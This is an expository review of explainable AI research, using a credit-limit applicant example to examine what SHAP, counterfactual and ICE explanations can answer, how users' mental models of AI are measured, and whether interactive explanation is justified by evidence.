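# Fitting explanations of AI to users' changing mental models: measures, and the case for interactive explanation

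## What explanations of AI are meant to do for their users

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it deals with opaque models such as neural networks, whose calculations are available to inspect but which few people can interpret as reasons. An engineer may want an explanation in order to find a fault in the model. End users, who use an AI system or are affected by its output but did not build it, more often want to know why the system produced a particular output and what to do about it.

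### One applicant, three explanations

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, recast a public set of home-equity loan records as applications for a higher credit card limit. They trained a small neural network on six features of each applicant, such as the on-time payment rate, to score the likelihood of approval. The network reached 73% accuracy. One applicant, whom they call Alex, scores 31. If the bank requires a score of at least 50, it will refuse Alex, who might then get any of three explanations.

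A feature importance explanation divides the score among the six features. Xuan and colleagues computed theirs with SHAP, a method that comes from game theory. SHAP starts from the average score across applicants and adds one contribution per feature until the total equals Alex's own score:

31 = average score + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ + c₆

Each contribution c is the change in the expected score when Alex's value for that feature is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which the six values could be revealed. A negative contribution means that Alex's value lowered the score.

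A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to Alex's record that would lift the score to 50. The search checks variants of the record that differ more and more from the real one until one reaches 50.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the score across one feature's possible values while the other five features are held at Alex's values. There are six curves, one for each feature.

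The scope of an explanation is the set of questions it can answer, not including those it only seems to answer. Xuan and colleagues asked four questions about Alex, and no single explanation answers all of them.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most to the score of 31? | Yes | No | No |
| Did Alex's present value of a feature help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
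| Would a higher value of that feature raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of the "No" entries are counterintuitive. A negative contribution does not show whether Alex should increase or decrease a feature. Suppose that the score rises with the number of loans up to three and falls after that. The contribution may be negative whether Alex has six loans or none, but another loan would lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second. The chart of contributions can look the same in both cases. The counterfactual lists the smallest combination of changes that brings the score to 50, so it can omit a feature that greatly lowered the score if correcting that feature would require a larger overall change. A steep ICE curve shows that the score would respond if Alex's value changed, but the current value may still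 be near the average and contribute almost nothing.

One of the "Yes" entries rests on a generous reading. A single ICE curve shows whether changing one feature would be enough. Participants in the study added up the gains from several curves, which Xuan and colleagues count as within scope. But in a neural network the effect of one change can depend on another, so the sum is only an estimate.

These mistakes are easy to make. Nine people with no training in machine learning answered the four questions using one explanation at a time. They generally understood what each explanation showed, but all nine ranked the features by the size or shape of the ICE curves, seven assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and four inferred the direction of change from the contributions. They rarely concluded that the information was missing. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations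 "leaky" because readers need to know how an explanation was constructed to see where its scope ends, and those details are hidden. Nine interviews are too few to show how common each error is among bank customers, though an error that all nine made is unlikely to be rare.

### Local and global, static and interactive

All three of Alex's explanations are local, meaning they concern one output for one person. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, such as which features weigh most across all applicants. People treat local explanations as global without noticing. Every participant in the interviews assumed that the trends in Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants.

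Researchers disagree about whether users need explanations of single decisions or of the whole system. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on the first kind, called local explanations, arguing that people lose trust when they cannot make sense of particular decisions they have seen. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a long literature review, argue that a reason for one decision does not tell users how the system works, which most of them want to understand for future use. The answer probably depends on the user. Alex has one refusal to deal with, while a loan officer who sees the model's scores every day needs to know where it tends to go wrong.

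Explanations also differ in what the user can do with them. If the bank prints the three charts in a letter, Alex has a static explanation, which comes once, in a fixed form, with no way to ask for more. An interactive explanation is any that the user can steer. Examples include a slider that changes one input, an explanation dashboard on which the user picks among several charts, and a conversational explainer, which answers questions about the AI over several turns. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, define interactivity more narrowly as the ability to answer a user's follow-up questions, which would exclude the slider.

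### How the question arose

Researchers built explanations into AI systems long before neural networks were widely used. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied hand-written rules, often drawn from specialists. One of them, the medical system MYCIN, let doctors ask why it had not reached some other conclusion. Explanations in these early systems mostly restated the rules, which disappointed people because a summary of a program's inner workings does not by itself make the program understandable.

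A second generation of systems tried to take account of the person asking. Mueller and colleagues describe one from 1984, by Wallis and Shortliffe, that adjusted its explanations to users' self-rated expertise and preferred level of detail. They also describe SHERLOCK, a tutoring system that taught the repair of electronic circuits. In a 1995 test, apprentices with three years' experience who had trained on SHERLOCK did better than technicians with ten years or more. Mueller and colleagues offer this result as evidence for modelling the user, but it is weak support because Gott, who ran the test, attributed the gain to the realism of the practice.

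By the end of the 1980s some researchers had concluded that modelling the user in advance was not enough. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, argued that explanation requires a dialogue, and criticised the expert systems of the day because they could neither clarify an explanation nor take a follow-up question in context. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models*, objected on practical grounds to the general assumption in work on tailored explanation that the system already had a detailed and correct description of its user. Writing a description by hand for every user takes too long and invites errors, and no one could guarantee that one assembled by a program was correct. Their system therefore made a reasonable first attempt and relied on the user to object, even if only with a "Huh?". It kept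 a record of the plan behind each explanation, including its assumptions about the user, so that it could work out which part had failed and try again.

Interest then faded along with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues call the two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter". Research revived in the 2010s as neural networks spread, and the largest single effort came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced its XAI programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst. The programme planned to evaluate explanations through experiments that measured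 users' satisfaction, mental models (their working beliefs about how the system behaves), performance and trust. The first experiments were to compare a system with full explanations, the same system with partial ones or none, and a conventional system that could not explain its outputs. The plan did not include a comparison between a fixed explanation and one that the user could question.

Miller's paper, circulated from 2017 and published in a journal in 2019, accused the field of relying on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson. His direct evidence on research practice was a small sample of papers, but Jacovi and colleagues (2022) made a similar criticism in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They argued that inventors of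 explanation methods typically defend them by their mathematical properties, which may be unrelated to what the recipient needs. Miller proposed starting instead from research on how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, so Alex's question is really "why 31 and not 50?" They expect one or two causes, selected from many, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also shape an explanation to what they think the listener believes.

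That last finding is the main point of *Considerations on explainable AI and users' mental models* (2019), by Rutjes, Willemsen and IJsselsteijn. They reason that if the aim of explaining is understanding, XAI succeeds when the user understands the system well, so the explainer has to capture the user's mental model and take account of it while explaining. Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, still recommends that they prioritise studying users' mental models over inventing more methods.

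### The argument for interactive explanation

Put together, these ideas make a case for interactive explanation that runs as follows.

1. An explanation aims at understanding in a particular person.
2. What that person takes from it depends on what they already believe.
3. Those beliefs differ between people and change.
4. So no fixed explanation suits every user at every time.
5. Interaction lets a system find out what a user believes and respond.
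6. So explanations should be interactive.

Step 1 makes understanding the goal of explanations. No experiment could refute that goal, but one can reject it. A bank might publish explanations to satisfy a regulator or reassure its customers, and Mueller and colleagues warn that a justification can lead people to rely on a system without teaching them anything about its limits. Most of the field accepts understanding as the goal, according to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), but knows little about how to measure it. The later claims about what improves understanding need such a measure.

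*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) describes explanation as "an interaction" rather than a property of statements, because what counts as an explanation depends on the user's needs, knowledge and goals. This makes the conclusion true by definition, since even the bank's letter is interactive in that sense if it happens to meet Alex's needs. Step 6 makes the stronger claim that users should be able to steer.

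Steps 2 and 3 make factual claims, so they need evidence. Liao and colleagues describe an explanation as an attempt to fill the gap between what a person understands now and what they must understand for their purpose. This description makes step 2 plausible but doesn't test it. Testing it would require checking whether people with different beliefs draw different conclusions from the same explanation. The interviews about Alex provide partial evidence. Four of the nine participants drew a false conclusion about direction from the feature importance chart, and the study reports no such conclusion from the other five. But no one recorded what the nine believed beforehand, so the difference may have another cause.

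Step 3 claims that users' beliefs about a system differ and that they keep changing, but the second claim is less secure. Block and Ragan, of the University of Florida, treat users' understanding as continually changing with use, so they ask people to describe a system repeatedly as they work with it. However, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), from the DARPA programme, reports that users quickly form deeply entrenched mental models, and that replacing the wrong ones takes consistent and compelling explanations. If that is typical, beliefs change little after the first encounters, and the timing of an explanation may matter more than its ability to adapt to the user.

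Step 4 is a modest inference from the first three steps, because it is true if just two users have conflicting needs. Even so, a well-chosen fixed explanation might serve nearly everyone nearly as well as an interactive one.

Step 5 is another factual claim, about what systems can do. Moore and Paris avoided the difficulty of finding out what users believe by letting them complain when an explanation fails. That works only for users who notice the failure. Someone who has wrongly concluded from the feature importance chart that more loans would help believes they have understood it, so they have no reason to ask anything.

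The last step also assumes that interaction is worth the time and effort it takes, and that it does more good than alternatives such as a version of the letter for each broad group of applicants, or a line under each chart listing questions the chart can't be used to answer. To establish this, researchers would have to give some people a fixed explanation and others an interactive one based on the same information, then compare what the two groups understand and how well they decide.

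## What a mental model of an AI system is

To compare what two groups understand about an AI system, researchers have to decide what counts as understanding it. They commonly look for a good mental model, one that lets a person predict what the system will do and decide what to do with it. The concept is much older than explainable AI and began as a hypothesis about thought in general.

### Where the concept comes from

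In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) suggested that people think by running a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads. Someone designing a bridge translates it into symbols such as numbers, reasons from those to other symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction about the real bridge. This is cheaper than building one bridge after another and testing each with a train.

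Craik compared the process to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It combines oscillations of various frequencies so that its output rises and falls much as the tide does, though it looks nothing like the sea. For Craik, a model has to work the same way as the original only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". He added that every model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates. Whether a mental model is good enough therefore depends on what the person using it needs to predict.

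Forty years later, Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, applied the idea to people using machines. He distinguished four things, which in the case of Alex's credit application would be:

- the target system, t: the trained network that scores applicants;
- a conceptual model of it, C(t): the account that the bank's engineers would give of the network;
- the user's mental model, M(t): perhaps little more than Alex's belief that borrowing a lot counts against you;
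- a scientist's conceptualisation of that mental model, C(M(t)): what a researcher concludes about Alex's beliefs after an interview.

Engineers and teachers invent conceptual models, which should be accurate, consistent and complete, but users' own mental models usually have none of these qualities. Norman watched experienced people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each new problem, even on calculators that didn't need clearing. Many knew the extra presses might be pointless, but the habit worked on every calculator and saved them from remembering the rules for each one. Norman thought this was a sensible simplification. He asked only that a mental model be functional, which means above all that it lets a person predict what the system will do.

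*Building Shared Mental Models between Humans and AI for Effective Collaboration* (Kaur, Williams and Lasecki, 2019) applies Norman's account to people who work alongside AI, and proposes that the AI should also have a model of the person. The proposed model covers how the person does the shared task. Step 5 of the argument for interactive explanation needs a model of what the person believes about the AI, which is harder to obtain.

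### Trust, expertise and reading a chart

Other things, such as trust in the system, are easily mistaken for a good mental model. Suppose the bank's system scores self-employed applicants too low. One loan officer has noticed this and overrides the system whenever such an applicant comes up, so she has a good mental model but limited trust. A colleague who accepts every score trusts the system completely but couldn't say which applicants it gets wrong.

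Knowledge of lending is also different from a mental model of the system. A branch manager with thirty years' experience may be the best judge of who will repay a loan, yet still assume that the system takes a recent divorce into account, as he would, when it has no information about divorces. The engineer who trained the network knows exactly what information it receives but may know nothing about lending.

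A person can understand one explanation without understanding the system. Alex might read the counterfactual correctly and still be unable to predict anyone else's score. Conversely, the officer who overrides the system can predict many people's scores but may never have seen a feature importance chart. So asking Alex in a questionnaire whether the letter was clear, or whether the bank's system seems trustworthy, doesn't measure Alex's mental model of the system.

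### Soundness and completeness

A mental model can contain false beliefs, and it can lack true ones. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from formal logic to separate these faults in explanations. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it states about the system is true, and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system. The same terms can describe a user's beliefs. Let B be the user's beliefs on the matters relevant to their task, and T all the truths on those matters. Then:

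soundness = (number of beliefs in B that are true) ÷ (number of beliefs in B)

completeness = (number of truths in T that the user believes) ÷ (number of truths in T)

If ten facts matter to a loan officer, and she holds five beliefs, four of them true, her mental model has a soundness of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.4. The formulas are idealised because nobody can list every relevant truth about a neural network, and some truths matter more than others. Definitions of these terms also vary. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* defines completeness as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour, which is closer to what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness.

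Kulesza and colleagues wanted to know which of the two improves users' mental models more. They built a music recommender that first found 15 people with similar tastes to the participant's among about 200,000 Last.fm listeners and took artists from their favourites. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it.

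The most sound explanations described the actual vote among the trees. The medium version described a single tree that approximated the vote, and the least sound version gave only one feature, so it might attribute a choice to loudness alone. To vary completeness, the researchers showed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners. The medium and most complete versions also showed how certain the system was, and the most complete version added a flow chart of the whole process.

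The researchers scored each participant's mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Most people who received the medium explanations ended up near the bottom, although the researchers had expected those explanations to strike the best balance. Participants whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete took three of the top four places. High soundness without completeness produced some of the worst mental models. Participants who saw the real vote among the trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times each on average, compared with 3.3 for the others.

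One group received complete explanations with low soundness. On average, its members had the second-best mental models in the study, but the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from this group. Some members could see that loudness was unlikely to be the only factor.

With four or five people in each group, the ranking could easily change in a larger study. A more reliable result, because it doesn't depend on comparing the groups, is that every participant at some point assumed the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all of them had been given a full list of its inputs. Giving readers a complete list does not guarantee that they will absorb it. Similarly, the more recent *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* found that detailed explanations of training data shown all at once did not consistently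 help people criticise a system better than summaries did. When people could open the detail in stages, they took in more of it, and reported about as much mental effort as people who had only a summary. This supports a simple form of interaction, though one that doesn't require knowing what the user believes.

### Knowing when a system fails

Kulesza and colleagues scored people on how the recommender works, but a loan officer mainly needs to know when the system is wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this knowledge of the error boundary. For a system h that gives the output h(x) for an input x, the error boundary is a function f:

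f(x, h(x)) = true if the output is correct, and false if it is not

The decision boundary at Alex's bank divides the applicants the system would approve from those it would refuse. It differs from the error boundary, which divides the applicants the system classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, because the system makes mistakes among both approvals and refusals. In its simplest form, the officer's mental model is her guess at f, based on whatever she can see of each case.

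Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. Workers recruited online labeled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a label, and the worker could either accept it or press a button that computed the right one. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin erred.

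These payoffs show how little it helps to know a system's overall accuracy. If Marvin is right with probability p, a worker who always accepts earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents per round,

which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.8. Suppose Marvin is right in 80 rounds out of 100. A worker who knows only that figure can expect to earn nothing by accepting every time. A worker who also knows which 20 rounds to avoid earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents.

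Workers did learn from Marvin's mistakes. In one game, Marvin erred on every small circle. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles, was then surprised by its errors on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour was irrelevant. Workers scored higher when one combination of features described all the errors (such as red squares) than when there were two (such as red squares and small circles), and their scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features. Randomness hindered learning most when it affected both sides of the boundary. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem group and none outside it, more and more workers chose the best action as the game went on. When it erred on 85% inside the group and 15% outside, the proportion stayed close to half.

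The game probably overstates how well people learn in this way. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, and the rest found out at once whether each choice was right. A loan officer waits months to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. She needs an explanation of where the system errs more than the workers did. Bansal and colleagues suggest developing such explanations, and point out that an explanation of how a system works may not reveal when it will fail.

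A recent experiment suggests that people who know more about how an AI system works can even supervise it less well. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026) gave 48 people a description of either what an AI writing assistant does or how it works, then asked them to write a cover letter with it. The assistant occasionally offered ungrammatical suggestions prepared by the researchers. People who had read how it works understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. This was one small study of one task, and the description of how the assistant works may simply have made it seem more competent.

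Knowing the error boundary might help Alex appeal, but it won't show Alex how to raise the score, because that depends on how the system responds to changes.

### Right predictions for wrong reasons

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi and colleagues propose that an explanation succeeds if it gives the user a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system do not contradict. They call these observations contrast cases, which are comparable situations, real or imagined, with a relevant difference. This standard applies to both Alex and the loan officer.

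One of their examples is an image classifier that labels a cat a carnivore, with the explanation that it detected whiskers. A user will naturally assume it detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass in the background for whiskers. Every picture of a whiskered cat on grass is consistent with the user's belief, but a picture with grass and no whiskers would contradict it if the classifier again responded as though whiskers were present.

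Coherence does not require the explanation to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues think an explanation probably can't be both readable and completely faithful to the system, so they accept one if a search finds no contradiction, and they leave society or regulators to decide how long a search is enough. When a contradiction does turn up, the user revises the mental model and tries again, which is why they regard explanation as ideally interactive. But coherence is easy to achieve when a user has seen few cases. Alex has seen only one score, which almost any theory would fit. Someone has to supply contrast cases, and a well-designed letter could include a few.

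Some users predict a system well for the wrong reasons. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans thought of a thermostat as a valve, like a car's accelerator, with a higher setting making the heat flow faster. A thermostat in fact switches the furnace on and off to hold a temperature, and a higher setting only keeps the furnace running for longer. People with the valve theory still predict correctly that the house will get warmer when they turn the dial up. They are wrong when they set the dial far too high and expect a cold house to heat faster.

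Kempton inferred the theories from interviews in Michigan and compared them with thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey, whose occupants he could not interview. He acknowledged that frequent adjustments might have come from family arguments about the temperature. A later study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, found adjustments consistent with the correct theory in 49% of 47 flats, but people can behave as a theory predicts without holding it.

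The same could happen with the bank's system. Suppose it weighs the length of an applicant's credit history, but an officer believes it weighs age. Older people usually have longer histories, so she predicts most scores correctly, but she will be wrong about a sixty-year-old who arrived in the country two years ago. She may also tell a young applicant that only time will help, or report the bank for age discrimination on mistaken grounds.

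Her mental model fits the system well enough to predict typical scores, but not to give advice or handle unusual applicants. Wrong reasons matter when they lead to wrong predictions in cases she will meet, or to wrong beliefs about what would change the outcome. Thinking in different terms from the system is not a fault in itself. Bansal and colleagues note that a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take prescribed medicine, which the AI's records omit, and so may have good reason to expect an error. Conversely, if the system relies on details the user can't see, cases that look identical to the user will get different results, and the system's errors will seem random.

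### Whose picture of the system counts

In *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, Schulz objects that the concept of a mental model favours developers over users. He argues that in Norman's scheme developers produce both the conceptual model of the system and the account of what users believe, so users have no real say in either. He also thinks Craik's emphasis on symbols ties the concept to symbolic AI, the approach based on explicit logic that dominated until the 1980s. Schulz would rather begin with the "algorithmic imaginary", media scholar Taina Bucher's term for people's ideas about what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be. He wants to extend it to developers, algorithms and interfaces, because users act on their ideas, and their actions change systems that learn from user behaviour.

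Two studies provide evidence for the imbalance. Kempton observed that when a folk theory and an expert theory disagree, people assume the folk theory is wrong, even though his own comparison found that both theories of the thermostat simplify and each leads to its own mistakes. In the music study, the researchers used their own list of correct statements to determine who had understood the recommender.

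But Norman separated the user's mental model, M(t), from a scientist's account of it, C(M(t)), because that account can be wrong, and he insisted that finding out what users believe requires observing them and running experiments. He therefore did not give developers authority over what users believe. Mental-model fit compares the user's beliefs with the system's behaviour, not with the engineers' account of it, so an officer who notices the problem with self-employed applicants before the engineers do has a better mental model than theirs in that respect. Craik used "symbolism" for any process that parallels another, including patterns of activity in the nervous system, and his tide predictor manipulates no logical statements. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that builds a theory of mental representation on his work, connects his ideas to current neuroscience and machine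 learning.

Schulz's objection has more force when applied to what counts as an error. An error boundary requires a right answer for every case. In Marvin's game the experimenters supplied one, but at the bank someone has to choose it. The bank might call a refusal correct if lending to applicants like Alex loses money overall, while Alex might call it wrong because Alex would have repaid. They could agree on everything the system does and still draw its error boundary in different places. Researchers who let the bank choose the right answers will give Alex's mental model a lower score because Alex disagrees with the bank about lending.

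## How users' mental models form and change

Step 3 of the argument for interactive explanation is that beliefs about a system differ between people and change. "Change" could mean that a loan officer revises her beliefs as she works with the scoring system, or that the bank retrains the system so that her beliefs stop being true. If officers hold different beliefs that don't change, the bank could ask each officer once what she believes and give her a leaflet that fits. If each officer's beliefs keep changing, the bank would have to keep asking. If the system changes, the bank needs to tell everyone who uses it what changed.

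Writers on explanation often do not distinguish these possibilities. *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2022), a position paper on explaining language models, argues that mental models depend on a person's background and evolve with use, so explanations should adapt progressively to users' changing expectations. It gives no data on how much mental models evolve. Studies that followed users for days or weeks suggest that they may change rather little.

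### Six weeks beside a door display

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) put screens outside the doors of four managers in a university's human resources department. The colour of each screen, from red to green, showed a statistical model's estimate of how interruptible the manager was. To train the models, the researchers had asked the managers to report their interruptibility once an hour for three months and related the answers to sensor readings of activity such as typing and talking. Eight of the managers' staff used the screens for six weeks. The researchers interviewed them once before the screens went up and four more times, about a week apart.

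The eight people had four different theories. Two thought the computer went through a list of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the manager was on the phone. Two thought it worked out what the manager was doing and then looked up how important that activity was. Three thought it compared the present level of activity with an average from the training period, which was closest to the truth. The eighth thought the computer predicted nothing and the manager set the colour by remote control. Before the study, they had all judged whether a manager was free in much the same way, by checking the door and listening for talk, so different habits don't explain the different theories.

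Each person described basically the same structure at every interview, although Tullio and colleagues had expected people to revise their theories often. People named fewer sensors as the weeks passed, but about as many correct ones (2.1 on average in the first week and 2.0 in the last), so the soundness of their beliefs about the sensors rose but the completeness did not. Their reasons for ruling out sensors were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen hadn't changed after a conversation in the manager's office.

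Explanations made no measurable difference. One of the two groups saw, below the colour, up to three features that had contributed most to the current estimate, but its theories were no more accurate than the other group's. People who learned of a new sensor from the screen had nearly always stopped mentioning it by the following week, except for sound.

A study of eight people in one department cannot show how common this stability is, and the participants had little reason to think hard about the screens. People said they had relied on the display in only 9 of the 43 short surveys they filled in at the doors. The researchers had also frozen the models after training to compare people's beliefs with a fixed target. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that people's mental models change just because they keep using a system.

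Later research has looked at where differences between users come from. In *Investigating the Role of Explainability and AI Literacy in User Compliance*, Kühl, Meske and colleagues (2024) had 562 people guess the ages of strangers in photographs with an AI's help. Participants' mental models partly accounted for the relationship between their AI literacy and their compliance with the AI's recommendations. The study measured mental models by asking how far people agreed with a set of statements, so it is evidence that beliefs vary with background, but it does not show whose beliefs were right.

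### What fifteen minutes of teaching did

Teaching can succeed where a list of features on a screen fails. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio service that they could adjust, for example by telling it to prefer garage rock. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use it. Half, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how it picked songs, including how it determined which artists were similar.

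The researchers then asked six questions, each about which of four actions would best achieve some goal, such as hearing more music like the Beatles. People also said how many of the four answers they could eliminate. The score was

score = c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + c₆k₆

where c is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and k is a measure of confidence from 1 to 4. Someone who was sure of every answer and always wrong would score −24.

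People who had received the extra teaching scored higher immediately afterwards and again five days later. Nobody took the test before the tutorial, but people were assigned to the groups at random, so the teaching is the most likely cause. Five days of use did not significantly change either group's average score. However, the people without the extra teaching came to rate their own understanding of the system as highly as the other group did, with their average rising from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

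Average scores stayed stable between the two tests, but some people's scores rose while others' fell. People whose scores rose most were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, and they spent less time on it. They also tended to be more satisfied with the music, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. These links were weak. Improvement accounted for about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort, and final scores did not predict satisfaction.

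It is also unclear what caused what. Among people who received the extra teaching, those whose scores rose more had made more adjustments, so they may have learned by adjusting. Kulesza and colleagues doubt this because the group without the extra teaching showed no such pattern. But someone who starts with a sound theory may learn more from each adjustment than someone who doesn't.

The tutorial differed from the door display in two ways that probably mattered. It explained how the system combined its information, whereas the display only listed inputs, and it came before people had formed their own theories. The workers in Marvin's game did learn from use alone, but they found out immediately whether each choice was right and lost money when it was wrong. Neither the radio's listeners nor the office staff got such feedback on their beliefs.

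### What keeps a wrong belief in place

An interviewer asked the office worker who believed in the remote control why the screen might be red when the manager was free. The worker answered that the manager might have finished what she was doing and not pressed the key. *Measures for explainable AI* uses the term "knowledge shields" for arguments like this, which let people keep a simple but misleading understanding. The worker's belief also survived the explanations. The worker was in the group that saw the contributing features, and took them for the manager's own justification of the colour she had chosen. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also warn that when a faithful explanation conflicts with a belief that the user won't give up, the user finds a way to explain the conflict away.

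In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured how much people's existing beliefs affect what they take from an explanation. They asked 153 German property professionals how much each of three features of a flat added to its price per square metre: its city, whether it had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The professionals then estimated the prices of eight flats. Some worked unaided, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw each feature's SHAP contribution to the prediction. Afterwards, all stated their beliefs again. On average, beliefs moved by about €166 among those who worked unaided, €165 among those who saw only predictions, and €299 among those who also saw explanations.

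Bauer and colleagues treated the later belief as a mixture:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

The explanation's pull is the weight placed on it, 1 − a. The estimated pull was about 0.47 when the explanation agreed with the earlier belief about whether the feature raised or lowered the price, and 0.30 when it disagreed. For beliefs that the professionals had held with confidence, it was about 0.45 when the explanation agreed and 0.15 when it disagreed.

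Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, arguing that a rational learner would give an explanation the same weight in both cases. Their argument holds only if the learner is already sure how reliable the AI is. An explanation that contradicts a user's twenty years of experience in the property business is also a reason to doubt the AI, so giving it less weight may be partly sensible.

In their other experiment, 607 lay people decided whether to invest with borrowers described by ten traits. They relied most on agreeableness, although the explanations showed that it hardly affected the AI's predictions. They gave it less weight while they could see the explanations, but went back to their old weighting afterwards. By contrast, explanations that confirmed their suspicion of competitive borrowers had a lasting and excessive effect. People who saw explanations made the more profitable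 choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only predictions. The gap was about as large later, when nobody had help from the AI.

These beliefs were about flats and borrowers, and a property agent can change her mind about Green voters without changing her mind about how the AI works. The experiments are still better evidence than the interviews about Alex for step 2 (that what people take from an explanation depends on what they already believe), because Bauer and colleagues recorded the property professionals' beliefs beforehand. The experiments also suggest that the same explanation can make people's beliefs diverge. Bauer and colleagues give the example of recruiters who see that an AI counts being female against an applicant. Those who already think women are less productive would take this as confirmation, while the others would probably ignore it.

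First impressions can last too, though researchers disagree about how much. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. An AI helped by searching videos of the staff. All the students checked the same rules, but some started with those that showed the AI's strengths and others with those that showed its weaknesses. Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes, which Nourani and colleagues put down to relying on the AI too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, but underestimated the AI's accuracy on the things it was good at detecting.

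Explanations did not remove either effect. Students given explanations predicted the AI's output correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for students without them, on a task where guessing would give 50%. The students with explanations were still more confident in their predictions.

A larger study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker effects. Its 359 participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and they could accept the box or move it. The boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but some people saw most of the errors in the first half and others in the second. The order made no difference to how accurate or trustworthy they thought the AI was. The only clear effect was that people who saw most of the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes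 on difficult images (an average overlap of 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups).

Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. People could check the AI against what they saw in each blurred photograph. Nourani's students chose what to search for and which videos to watch, so an early belief could affect which evidence they saw later.

### Correcting a false belief

Science teachers have a similar problem with pupils who believe, for instance, that heavier objects always fall faster. Research has generally found that refutation texts, which state the wrong belief, explain why it is wrong and supply an alternative, change such beliefs more than texts that only state the truth. A refutation of the valve theory of thermostats would describe the theory, point out that the furnace gives out heat at the same rate whatever the setting, and then explain what the dial does.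 The usual explanation for the effect is that readers have both beliefs in mind at once and so notice the conflict. Someone who reads only the truth can remember it and still keep using the old belief.

The door display offered no such refutation to the person who believed in the remote control. It correctly reported that talking had contributed to the estimate, but this is compatible with a manager pressing a key. A refutation would have stated that nobody sets the colour. It could have added that the screen kept giving estimates when the office was empty, and then described how the computer had learned from the managers' hourly reports. Something similar seems to hold for misreadings of Alex's charts. Xuan and colleagues found that extra charts alone did not reliably correct them, but that it helped to explain what a chart could not show, and why, before supplying one that could.

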